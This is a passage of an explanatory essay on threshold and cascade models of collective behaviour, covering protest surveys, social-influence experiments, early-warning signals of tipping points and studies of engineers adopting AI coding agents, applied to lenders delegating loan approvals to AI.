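Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990 to find out why people had taken part in the protests. Many respondents believed that their own participation had made a difference. Opp and his colleagues took this as evidence that people protest because they overestimate their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently had they failed. She also thought the answers could not show whether people had overestimated their influence.

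Her counterexample has ten people, at least three of whom must join for a revolt to succeed. Each person has a private cost of joining, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and success is worth 1 to everyone. A person joins if the chance of being the deciding third participant exceeds their cost. If everyone expects nobody else to join, nobody does. But it is also self-fulfilling for everyone to expect each of the others to join with a probability of 3.6%, or of 28%, and the revolt then succeeds about 0.5% or 57% of the time, respectively. The distribution of costs is the same in all three cases, so an observer who had measured the costs would still need to know what each person expected of the others to predict the outcome.

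Opp replied, according to the Independent Institute's summary, that we learn much more about the protesters' actual attitudes from survey data than from Lohmann's formal model. He has a point, since the example contains no data about Leipzig. But a survey taken a year later can't recover people's thresholds in September 1989 either.

### An objection to cascade explanations

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that people can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, because beforehand a nation of secret opponents looks the same as a nation of contented citizens. The theory therefore can't predict whether a government will fall. If the government falls, the theorist can say that preferences were hidden, and if it survives, that they were sincere or that nothing triggered an uprising.

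This is a strong objection to using the theory for forecasting, but it is overstated, because the two nations can differ in observable ways. Before 1989, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig ran written polls, usually with more than 1,000 respondents, under conditions meant to guarantee anonymity. The polls showed a steep fall in young people's attachment to the East German state in the late 1980s. Someone with access to the results could have distinguished East Germany from a contented country. They could not have predicted when the revolution would come, because the polls measured how people felt about the state and not what they would do once a given number of others had taken to the streets.

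Slee also doubts the assumption that protest becomes safer as more people join. A government may ignore a small crowd and attack a large one, as in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Many who marched in Leipzig on 9 October feared the same, yet the crowd was much larger than a week earlier. People may have come because a large protest mattered more, in which case a threshold based on personal risk would misdescribe them.

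The difficulty Slee describes, in an essay he calls amateur rumination, also applies to lenders. A lender that has not delegated loan approvals to AI may be waiting for one more rival to do so, or may have decided against it for good, and counting adopters cannot show which. A regulator has an advantage over the observers of 1989 because it can ask lenders in confidence, and a lender risks little by admitting that it would follow its rivals. The answers would still be only as accurate as the lenders' own beliefs, which may be wrong about how much their competitors already use AI.

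### The same songs in different worlds

East Germany went through 1989 only once, so nobody can say how often the same people would have revolted if that autumn had begun again. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a summary in Atlas of Science by researchers who study tipping, notes that when an activist group fails, it is hard to know whether it would have succeeded with slightly more members. Experiments can help with this problem because researchers can run the same event several times.

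*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment with music. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands for free. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, and the researchers assigned participants to worlds at random. Differences between worlds in what became popular could therefore come only from who happened to arrive when and what they chose.

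The hits differed from world to world. The experiment measured each song's quality by its downloads among participants who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later described a song that ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

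In half of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other half, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded song at the top. The list made popularity more conspicuous, and both the gap between hits and failures and the differences between worlds grew. Stronger social influence made the results harder to predict from the songs themselves.

The surprise here came from chance, since a survey of every participant's tastes would have identified the better songs but not which song would win in a particular world. Macy and Evtushenko mention a later experiment that found similar unpredictability in political alignments.

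Salganik and Watts then tested the effect of false popularity rankings on 12,207 participants in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They inverted the ranking so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded less music overall.

The music experiment is a better guide to which AI system lenders choose than to whether they delegate, because its 48 songs competed for attention and the worlds differed in how the songs ranked. By analogy, it might be fairly predictable that most lenders will automate approvals, while their choice of vendor depends largely on which lenders moved first. Downloading a song was also free and did no harm to people who abstained, whereas a lender that doesn't automate can lose applicants to faster rivals. That pressure could push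 every world toward delegation.

### How much anyone could have predicted

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, separated two reasons why a forecast of success fails. The forecaster may lack data or a good model, or the system may be unpredictable even for someone who has both. They measured predictability as the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. If S is the eventual size of a cascade and X is everything the forecaster knows beforehand, the best possible forecast accounts for

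1 − E[Var(S | X)] / Var(S).

Var(S) is the variation across all cascades, and E[Var(S | X)] is the average variation among cascades that looked identical in advance. The share is 1 if identical starts always lead to identical outcomes, and 0 if the starting information doesn't help predict the outcome.

In the network of lenders with a common threshold of 18% and an average of 5.6 contacts, a randomly chosen first lender sets off a global cascade 26% of the time. Well-connected lenders succeed more often, but the first lender's number of contacts accounts for only about 5% of the variation between success and failure. An analyst with a complete map of who watches whom could predict every case, because nothing in Watts's model is random once the network and the first lender are fixed.

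Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely people would share posts on Twitter, using hundreds of millions of tweets and detailed information about the content, the users and their past success. Their best models accounted for less than half of the variation in cascade size. Most of the models' predictive power came from users' past success, and information about the content added little.

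A better model might have predicted more accurately, so this result alone cannot establish a limit. They therefore simulated messages spreading over a network similar to Twitter's, where they had complete information. Forecasts could be very accurate if all messages were equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. Slight differences in contagiousness, or small errors in estimating it, greatly lowered the attainable accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit was close to the accuracy they had achieved, and was probably lower for social systems where data is harder to get.

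These findings may not carry over to threshold cascades. In the simulations, messages spread like a disease, with each exposure having its own chance of success, so nobody waited for a certain fraction of their contacts to pass the message on. The forecasts also had to come before anyone shared the post, whereas regulators of lenders can revise theirs as adoption proceeds and look for the statistical warning signs that later researchers have proposed.

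### How large a minority must be

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, by Centola and three colleagues (2018), reports a well-known laboratory test of tipping. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, according to Research Live's *Tip the balance*, the researchers paired participants at random, showed them a picture of a face and asked each to propose a name for the person. Pairs earned money when the two proposed names matched. Each group soon settled on one name.

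The researchers then added to each group a committed minority of varying size, whose members always proposed a different name. Minorities below 25% of the group failed to displace the established name. Those of 25% or more succeeded, and between 72% and 100% of the group ended up using the new name. In one case, a single additional person made the difference between failure and success.

The prediction came from a model in which people remember a number of recent pairings and choose the name that would have served them best. Suppose they remember 12, use the name they met more often, and toss a coin if there is a tie. If 20% of a large group always propose the new name and everyone else starts with the old one, an ordinary participant will at first favour the new name 1.2% of the time by chance. This exposes others to the new name, but its use among ordinary participants levels off at about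 1.6%. If 25% always propose it, the share starts at 3.4% and keeps growing until everyone has switched. With a memory of 12 pairings, the tipping point therefore lies between 20% and 25%.

People with shorter memories are more often swayed by a chance run of encounters with the minority, so a smaller minority can win. The 25% tipping point is therefore specific to the game and to how much its players remember. Rufus Pollock's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a commentary on the paper, notes that activists have widely cited it as evidence that a committed 25% can tip a whole society, and that this reading is the controversial part. The experiment gives that reading little support, because participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and no institution defended the old one. Lenders with trained loan officers and a cautious regulator would be harder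 to convert, and a few that lose nothing by waiting might never follow.

The result supports the threshold models' claim that a small difference in the size of a minority can decide the outcome, which historical evidence could not settle. It does not show whether an observer can foresee a cascade that starts by itself, because the researchers chose who would move first and how many would do so.

### Predicting change from known incentives

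*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) came closer to a forecast. In a large laboratory experiment, groups first established a norm, and the experimenters then gradually changed the payoffs so that following it became worse for the group. Each participant had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the cost of behaving differently from others.

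A simplified version shows how payoffs determine a threshold. Suppose a player gains b from the new behaviour and loses c whenever a randomly chosen partner behaves differently. If a share r of the group has switched, a player who switches faces an expected loss of c(1 − r), while one who does not faces c·r. Switching pays once b is at least c(1 − r) − c·r, which means that r must be at least

½(1 − b/c).

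With c at 100 points and b at 20, the threshold is 40%. Raising b to 60 lowers the threshold to 20%. Everyone would then gain if all players switched, but if they all have these payoffs, none will switch first.

A threshold model based on the payoffs correctly predicted in 96% of instances whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm. Many still kept it when participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Helping participants reach a common understanding of the benefits of change allowed most groups to abandon the norm. The first people to abandon it tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more, so it was also partly predictable who would start a cascade.

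This experiment is the strongest evidence that threshold models can predict tipping, but the researchers knew the incentives, which no forecaster outside a laboratory does. They had set the incentives themselves, so participants could not conceal how much a switch was worth, and the researchers did not have to ask for thresholds or infer them from behaviour. Because the model included the whole distribution of payoffs, hidden thresholds and misleading averages could not cause surprises. Chance and people's departures from the model together accounted for the 4% of instances that it got wrong.

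Kuran's society A shows how accurately a survey would have to measure thresholds to predict a cascade. If it recorded one person's threshold as 10% when the true figure was 20%, researchers would expect nine open opponents and find one. As with Granovetter's firms, such errors matter most near a tipping point.

Other studies supply parts of a field forecast. Lazzaro and colleagues measured thresholds with real payments but did not use them to predict a later cascade. Dozier predicted adoption in Korean villages he had left out of his estimates, with mixed success. Watts and Dodds report that the economist Peyton Young found that a threshold model explained the spread of hybrid corn in the United States better than a disease-like one, but Young was explaining an adoption that had already happened.

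A comparable test for lending would have to begin before the outcome was known. A regulator could ask each lender in confidence how many rivals would have to automate loan approvals before it did the same, which rivals it watches, and how many it believes have already automated. The regulator could then publish a range of forecasts and compare them with adoption two years later. If lenders' answers changed whenever a better AI model appeared, the regulator could see this in the comparison too, because the forecasts would err in the same direction across the industry.

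## 2009 to 2026: what warning a threshold cascade gives

Asking lenders for their thresholds works only if the lenders know them and answer honestly. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked instead for a precursor, a measurable change that appears before a cascade and could warn of it.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

The best-known warning sign is critical slowing down. As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the pull back to its usual state weakens. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explained why this should happen in systems as different as fisheries, financial markets and the climate. The pull, whatever its source, vanishes at the tipping point, and in most models it starts to weaken long before that.

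The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Where nobody can do that, ordinary events supply the disturbances. Let y be the system's distance from equilibrium, and suppose that a fraction a of it remains after each period while a new random disturbance arrives:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + σ·ε(t).

Here ε is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the disturbances. The fraction a is also the correlation between y in one period and y in the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. The variance of y is σ²/(1 − a²). When recovery slows, a rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit, even though the disturbances stay the same size.

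Scheffer and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fish stock. When the maximum harvest rate rose from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse, the standard deviation of the stock rose from 0.016 to 0.091 and the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90. They add that a sluggish system may respond less to each disturbance, which could in principle lower the variance. In most models, however, the variance rises.

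### The signs in Granovetter's industry

In Granovetter's model, if some event adds a few delegating firms for one round, the next round's total is higher by that number times the reaction slope, a. The table applies this to the industry with an average threshold of 25%, assuming the industry is so large that one firm is a small disturbance.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Reaction slope, equal to the autocorrelation | Rounds until a temporary disturbance shrinks to a tenth | Variance, compared with firms that ignore one another | Firms that one permanent extra adopter finally brings in, counting itself |
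|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 12.2 | 0.91 | 24 | 5.8 | 11 |

The warning signs all change in the expected direction, but they come late. The low equilibrium disappears when the standard deviation of thresholds reaches about 12.22. An industry that has gone from 10 to 12 has covered 90% of the distance, but the variance of its delegation level has only doubled, and most of the increase happens in the last tenth.

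The last column also fails in a small industry. Among 100 firms with a standard deviation of 12, one firm that delegated on its owner's orders and never went back would be enough to tip all the others.

Measuring these signs takes long records. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, recommend at least 50 samples to estimate a standard deviation reliably, which still leaves an error of about 10%. If lenders reconsidered their procedures every quarter, collecting 50 samples would take twelve and a half years. Thresholds would have to stay almost constant throughout, and the analyst would need a second record from a later period to see whether anything had changed.

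The warning signs also appear only if some firms stop delegating while others start. If lenders can't go back after dismissing their loan officers, adoption never fluctuates around an equilibrium, so its variance gives little warning. The last column of the table still applies because it counts only new adopters.

A free trial that gave every lender three months of automatic approvals would come close to the direct test. When the trial ended and most lenders went back to using loan officers, a regulator could measure how long automatic approvals took to fall to their earlier level. If that took a month after one trial and six months after a similar trial two years later, the change would be better evidence of how close lenders were to a cascade than a steady count of adopters.

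### A plateau after the tipping point

An industry can also look settled when it has already tipped. In the one with a standard deviation of 12.3, adoption moves slowly past the sixth firm. For the first 15 rounds, each round adds fewer firms than the one before, just as in an industry that is settling down. An industry at 12.2 would stop for good at 5.5 firms. After ten rounds, it would have 4.9 delegating firms, and the industry at 12.3 would have 5.6. New adoptions would come about once every twelve rounds at 12.2 and once every seven at 12.3, so nobody could tell the two industries apart in practice.

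Critical slowing down doesn't help here either. The reaction slope near the sixth firm is 0.98, so disturbances fade as slowly as they would just before a tipping point. An analyst who found slow recovery in either industry would know the industry was close to the boundary, but not on which side. An increase in new adoptions per round is useful evidence. It becomes noticeable around round 25, which leaves about ten rounds to act.

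### How far failed cascades get

Adoption is permanent in Watts's network model, so there are no fluctuations whose variance or autocorrelation could be measured. But the size of failed cascades can serve as a warning. By Watts's formula, the average size of a vulnerable cluster grows without limit as a network approaches the cascade window. An observer can't see the clusters, but can count how many lenders follow each one that delegates for its own reasons. A random first lender tips z_v others on average, and each of those tips an average of R more, where R is the gain ratio. The expected number of followers is therefore z_v/(1 − R), which has the same form as Granovetter's multiplier.

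The next table keeps every threshold at 18% and lets lenders gradually come to watch fewer rivals. The window opens at 5.76 contacts.

| Mean number of contacts | Gain ratio | Average vulnerable cluster, counting zero for stable lenders | Average followers of a random first lender | First lenders that nobody follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 30% |
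| 6 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 18 | 18% |
| 5.8 | 0.99 | 40 | 128 | 16% |

This can be reconciled with Watts's view that a network just inside the upper edge looks stable. At the 6.14 contacts of his simulations, the formula gives about 11 followers per seed. That is tiny compared with the one cascade that reached everybody, but nine times the number at eight contacts. Someone who examined an industry at only one moment would see small cascades and conclude that it was stable, but records kept while lenders slowly narrowed their attention would show the failures growing.

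Records of this kind need many trials. With 20 first lenders, the standard error of the average is about 0.4 followers at eight contacts, so the estimate of 1.2 is fairly good. At six contacts the standard error is about nine, because a few long cascades account for most of the total. That is precise enough to distinguish the estimate of 18 from 1.2, but too imprecise to show how near the edge is. The observer must also know which lender followed which, and lenders don't publish that.

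Trials can also cause the cascade that the observer is trying to predict. In the industry of 4,500 lenders that 37 spontaneous adopters eventually tip, the first few bring in an average of 1.2 followers each. By the 37th, the average has risen to 3.3, because many lenders are now one adopter short of their thresholds. This rise is a real warning sign, but each yearly average would be based on only the four or five spontaneous adopters of that year.

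Everything so far assumes that the network changes gradually. Suppose instead that lenders keep eight contacts and their common threshold falls. The average cluster then stays at 1.8 members as the threshold drops from 16.6%, until the cascade window suddenly opens. The size of failed cascades therefore gives no warning.

Some warning returns if lenders' thresholds vary, as real ones surely do. Suppose the thresholds have a standard deviation of five percentage points. As their average falls from 20% to 19% and then 18%, the average cluster grows from 0.5 to 1.0 to 9.5, and the number of lenders who follow a random first lender grows from 2.4 to 5 to about 50. The window opens just below 18%, and nearly all the growth comes in the last percentage point.

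Cluster sizes can give earlier warning if the observer tracks small clusters separately. *Percolation-based precursors of transitions in extended systems* (Rodríguez-Méndez, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2016) starts from a random network that gains links one by one. One cluster begins to span the network when members average one link each. The share of members in clusters of size s peaks earlier, at an average of (s − 1)/s links, after which larger clusters absorb them. The share in pairs therefore peaks at 0.5 links, and the share in groups of five at 0.8.

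One study tested a warning method on a simulated lake by linking places where phosphorus levels rose and fell together. The lake turned turbid at a nutrient input of 0.658. The links joined into one large cluster at 0.648, but pairs were most common at 0.635, so counting pairs gave a warning more than twice as far from the tipping point. The method used 1,000 snapshots of 4,900 places at each input level, far more data than any regulator has on lenders.

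### Tipping without slowing down, and slowing down without tipping

Critical slowing down occurs in one kind of tipping, where a stable state gradually weakens and then vanishes. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects cases that don't fit this pattern. In one model of prey and predators, the variance of the prey population falls as predation rises towards the level that wipes out the prey. In models of patchy vegetation, a change in one place can spread across the whole landscape long before any single place is near its own tipping point. Chance can also tip a system while its underlying condition stays the same. A study of 25 abrupt climate changes in the last ice age found no sign of slowing down beforehand, although later researchers have disputed this.

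The reaction slope can also give a false warning, as in Granovetter's model. If an industry's thresholds are spread very widely, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, and their average falls from 80% to 50% to 20%, adoption rises from 5% to 50% to 95% without a jump. The curve is never steep enough to cross the 45-degree line more than once. But as adoption rises from 5% to 50%, the slope rises from 0.22 to 0.89, and one extra adopter raises the total by nearly nine firms instead of 1.3. An analyst who knew only the slope would wrongly expect a tipping point.

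Boettiger and colleagues therefore argue that an analyst must first establish that the system can tip in the gradual way. That is hard for a new system unless the analyst has seen it, or one like it, tip before. They also found that no statistic consistently worked best and that the warning signs often fail at the noise levels of field data. They propose judging a sign by how many real transitions it catches for a given number of false alarms. A regulator might accept many false alarms if it only had to ask lenders to keep a human signature for six months, but would not if it had to ban automatic approvals.

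The most relevant exception for delegation to AI is a large, sudden change from outside. Scheffer and colleagues also treat this as a separate case, because a big enough push can move any system, however quickly it recovers from small ones. Suppose an industry has an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Its reaction slope is 0.21 and a disturbance disappears within two rounds, so every indicator looks safe. Then a much better AI model comes out, and the average threshold falls to 21%. The low equilibrium disappears immediately, and all the firms delegate within 16 rounds.

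No measurement taken before the release could have revealed this, because the old slope describes how firms react to one another at the old thresholds, and the release changes the thresholds. An observer could know in advance only how far thresholds would have to fall, about 3.6 percentage points in this case, and calculating that requires knowing the threshold distribution, which warning signs were supposed to make unnecessary.

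But adoption would still be below 10% eleven rounds after the release. If firms reconsider every quarter, a regulator would have almost three years to notice that new adoptions were not dying out. If AI agents or weekly software updates shortened a round to a week, the regulator would have less than three months.

### Warning signs on networks

Because long records are hard to get, some researchers compare many members at one moment instead of following one member over time. A regulator could do this with one snapshot a year, recording the share of loans that each lender approves automatically and calculating the variance across lenders.

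This works well on a uniform grid, where every place has the same normal state and any variation must come from disturbances. Lenders are not like that. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that on an uneven network the expected variance across members is the sum of two parts:

E[V] = S + Φ.

S is the variance of the levels at which members would settle if nothing disturbed them, and Φ is the variance that disturbances add. As a tipping point nears, Φ grows without limit, while S stays finite and can fall. If lenders that watch many rivals normally automate 40% of their loans and the others 10%, that gap makes up most of S. As the gap closes, the total variance could shrink even though Φ is rising.

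Φ can fail to give a warning because it measures differences between members, so a fluctuation that moves them all up and down together adds nothing to it. It can also fail if disturbances don't reach the members that set off the critical fluctuation, and these need not be the members in which it is most visible. A regulator watching the right lenders could see little because the shocks were hitting others.

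Other popular statistics are even less dependable. Masuda shows that skewness, kurtosis and a measure of similarity between neighbours all approach values that depend on the network, so neither a rise nor a fall always signals danger. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, generally levels off near the tipping point.

MacLaren and colleagues had already tested six such statistics in simulations on 35 networks, using four models of how members behave, including the spread of disease and the interaction of species. The best statistic depended on the case, though the coefficient of variation and skewness tended to do best. Masuda's result suggests that this ranking may not hold in other cases, since it doesn't follow from any general property of tipping points. The statistics were more reliable on these uneven networks than on a square grid.

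One practical remedy is to record each member's normal level while the system is still far from tipping and subtract it from later readings. Masuda reports that this makes the variance in particular a better warning signal. For delegation, someone would have to start measuring now, and the baseline would go out of date whenever a new AI model changed what lenders consider normal.

Another approach is to watch only a few members. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, studied networks where some members tip well before others. Watching five well-chosen members often gave as good a warning as watching all of them and sometimes a better one. When members were moving to the higher state, the five to watch were those that had not yet moved but whose contacts pushed them hardest. When members were falling back, the five to watch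 were those with the least support from their contacts.

The best five members to watch changed after every stage. In lending, a regulator would watch the lenders that still use loan officers but compete with the heaviest users of automation, and would update the list as these lenders switched to automation. It would need to know which lenders watch which others. If it didn't know this, the same study suggests choosing the members whose own behaviour varies most.

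Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, found that the variance of each member is a better sign of an approaching cascade than the covariance between members, although one might expect lenders to start moving together as a cascade approaches. In one chain of four members, the variances of the two end members separated safe from dangerous conditions with a score of 7.8, and adding the covariance between them lowered the score to 6.8. Larger simulations showed the same pattern.

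These studies fit yes-or-no choices poorly. In most of them, each member has a level that can move up or down under constant small disturbances, and the simulation lets everything settle before changing the conditions slightly. The share of loans that a lender approves automatically might behave like that for a while, but closing its loan department is a yes-or-no choice.

### Vaccine opinion before a measles outbreak

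Opinion about vaccines fits a threshold model more closely, because people tend to follow the view common around them. *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos, Bury and colleagues, 2017) looked for warning signs before a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Vaccination among California kindergartners had been declining since 2010.

In their model, x is the share of people who favour vaccination, and it changes at the rate

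κx(1 − x)(−ω + I + δ(2x − 1)).

I is the share of people infected, ω the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease, δ the strength of social norms and κ how fast people learn from one another. With no infection, support recovers if x is above ½(1 + ω/δ) and collapses if it is below. When ω is half of δ, the tipping point is 75%.

The model shows why recovery slows. If nearly everyone favours vaccination, a small group of doubters shrinks at a rate of κ(δ − ω). As fear of the vaccine grows and ω approaches δ, that rate falls to zero and the doubters persist. An outbreak raises I, which pushes people back towards vaccination, so the population can approach the tipping point and then retreat.

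The researchers collected tweets about measles from 2011 to 2016 and used a computer program to sort most of them by attitude. The California tweets included about 113,000 in favour of vaccines and 102,000 against. Among the favourable tweets, the variance, the autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation all rose in the years before the outbreak and fell afterwards. Google searches showed much the same pattern.

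The national data were less consistent. The variance rose in both national sets of favourable tweets, but the autocorrelation rose in only one and the coefficient of variation rose only in the other. Among tweets against vaccines, the autocorrelation rose beforehand in one of three data sets, and the coefficient of variation mostly fell. The model reproduced that fall, because the average number of opponents grows from a very small base.

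The model also shows that a single history can prove little. In 500 simulated runs that approached the tipping point and retreated, the variance of favourable opinion rose and then fell as expected in only 66%, and the other two statistics did so in 63% and 67%. Even if the theory were exactly right, a real population would fail to show the pattern about a third of the time.

California never tipped. Pananos and colleagues interpret the record as a near miss, which has some support because simulated outbreaks far from a tipping point left all the statistics flat. Growth in the number of Twitter users could explain the rise but not the later fall. Still, a near miss can't confirm that the signs precede a collapse. The researchers also had to assume that fluctuations in the number of tweets reflect fluctuations in what the whole population thinks.

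*Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (2026), a simulation study, casts doubt on that assumption. Its model treats social media as a separate part of the system. Variance and autocorrelation calculated from that part predicted the emergence of disease no better than chance, whatever the form or strength of the noise. An analyst who tracked press coverage of automated lending to learn how close lenders were to delegating would be relying on the same kind of link.

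Warning also depends on slow change. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* (2020) reports critical slowing down in simulations of a measles-like disease, some with detailed contact networks. But vaccination in those simulations fell steadily from 92% to 70% over 15 years, and few lenders expect AI models to improve that gradually.

### The used electric-car market

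The most ambitious attempt to find early warning signals in a market is a study of used cars in Britain, *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025). They used daily data from the sales website Auto Trader for January 2018 to July 2023 to calculate the share of advert views that went to electric cars, and treated the dominance of petrol and diesel cars as the stable state. They called the signals "opportunity" signals because they regarded a switch to electric cars as desirable.

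Five events made the share jump. The government announced a ban on new petrol cars in February 2020 and brought its date forward that November. Fuel ran short in September 2021, and prices spiked in March and June 2022. After each jump, the researchers measured how long the share took to fall three-quarters of the way back to its earlier level. That time grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. The autocorrelation and variance also rose over the whole period, and chance alone would rarely produce such trends.

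Some price ranges seemed to have tipped. Views of electric cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 began to climb steeply in December 2022, after both statistics had risen. But when the researchers split the market by price, most of the trends were no longer statistically significant.

In the published reviews, one reviewer pointed out that the statistics came from overlapping two-year windows, so a single spike affects hundreds of consecutive values and can create a trend by itself. Another thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect an electric market from a handful of slow recoveries. Boulton and colleagues replied that the trends persisted with shorter windows and stronger filtering of the spikes, but accepted that five recovery times were too few to test for significance.

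The two spikes with the shortest recovery times also had a different cause: they followed announcements about the distant future, while the later ones followed problems with the supply or price of petrol. An announcement is over in a day, but high fuel prices last for weeks and give people a reason to keep looking at electric cars. Interest could therefore have faded more slowly after 2021 even if petrol cars' hold on the market had not weakened.

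Outside causes may also explain the apparent tipping. Many new electric cars were leased for three years in 2020, and from March 2023 they reached the used market and pushed prices down. Boulton and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the rise in views. They also note that a sudden push, such as a worldwide ban on new petrol cars, could tip a market without any warning signal. They think a signal appeared in the car market because regulations had tightened gradually for years.

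The dealer Fraser Brown told a trade meeting in July 2026 that the used electric car market had grown by 32% in the first quarter, on top of a 45% rise over the previous 12 months (Broker News, *Used electric car market at tipping point*, 2026). Growth that fast is consistent with a market that has tipped. It is also consistent with buyers who each worked out the savings for themselves, and Brown named higher petrol and diesel prices as one of the causes.

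## 2025 to 2026: whether decisions to hand work to AI follow peers

Counts of AI users, like sales figures for electric cars, don't show whether people copy one another or react separately to the same cause. Some recent studies separate the two better, either by tracking a new tool's spread through a single company week by week or by telling randomly chosen firms how many of their competitors use AI.

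### Coding agents at Microsoft

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its software engineers two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. An engineer types a request, and the agent runs commands to carry it out. An engineer who lets the agent do a job she used to do herself has delegated it.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, had data on both the engineers who adopted a tool and those who could have but did not, which earlier studies of such tools mostly lacked. They studied all Microsoft employees with software-engineering job titles, except those who had been given Claude Code, who faced a different choice, and those who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. For each engineer and each week until 29 April, they recorded whether the engineer opened Copilot CLI for the first time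 and calculated which of the engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days.

The table compares engineers whose colleagues used the tool with engineers who had no users in the same group of colleagues. Continued use means using the tool on at least five of the first 14 days.

| Colleagues who had recently used Copilot CLI | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of those who exchange code reviews with the engineer | +54% | a similar rise |
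| At least a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rise of 216% multiplies them by 3.16. If an engineer with no users around her has a 2% chance of trying the tool in any week, the same engineer among many users would have a chance of about 6%. Over the 16 weeks of the study, her chance of trying it would be 28% with no users around her and 63% with many.

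In Granovetter's model, each engineer would switch from no to yes once a particular share of her colleagues used the tool. These results cannot show whether anyone did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues sorted the shares into four bands (none, up to 10%, 10% to 25%, and more than 25%), so an engineer with just over a quarter of her colleagues using the tool counts the same as one with all of them using it. They report that the odds of adoption rose with the share of code reviewers who used the tool, but strict individual thresholds would also produce a smooth rise across thousands of engineers if they differed from person to person.

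The size of the response is more informative. The Microsoft study's statistical model has much the same form as Macy and Evtushenko's fuzzy threshold. In their simulations, a rise of 25 percentage points in participation multiplied a member's odds of taking part by about 150, compared with 3.16 at Microsoft for a rise of at least 25 points. The comparison is loose, because the Microsoft figure is for the chance of starting in a given week. Still, either the engineers follow their thresholds very loosely or their thresholds vary very widely. Either would flatten Granovetter's curve, possibly enough to remove the tipping point.

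The same result could also arise without any influence between engineers. Suppose that each week, whatever their colleagues do, 6% of the engineers in keen teams who have not yet tried the tool do so, and 2% in reluctant teams. After a month or two, most engineers surrounded by users would be in keen teams, and the comparison would show the same threefold odds. Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that they cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar engineers to cluster. They compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division, which removes the effect of company-wide news but not of differences between teams within a division.

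The pattern in the table gives some reason to doubt that engineers were copying their peers. People who read each other's code are well placed to copy each other, yet the strongest association is with the larger group under one senior manager. That would be expected if the manager had encouraged everyone or sent them to the same training. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) instead attributes the pattern to engineers inferring from the wider group what the organization values. Microsoft could have tested for peer influence by giving early access to randomly chosen engineers and seeing whether their teammates followed.

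### Trying and staying

Granovetter's model assumes that people who join stay, at least until the group settles. Engineers can try a coding agent and then stop using it, and the factors that predicted trying one did not always predict continued use. Engineers who had used GitHub's older assistant for at least 60 days that autumn had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers who had never used it, but slightly lower odds of continuing. The engineers who had produced the most code before the rollout had 31% higher odds of continuing than those who had produced none. Adopters completed an estimated 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, which gave many of them a reason to continue regardless of what their peers did.

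Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that first use is largely social and continued use largely behavioural. Their figures support a weaker claim, that colleagues' use seems to matter at both stages but much more at the first. The association with use by colleagues under the same senior manager shrank from 216% for first use to 66% for continued use, which is still twice the figure for the busiest coders.

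Soon after the study period, an internal announcement said that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers ended their count on 29 April so that these engineers would not look like voluntary adopters. An outsider counting only Copilot CLI users would probably have seen a wave of adoption that summer and could easily have mistaken it for a cascade.

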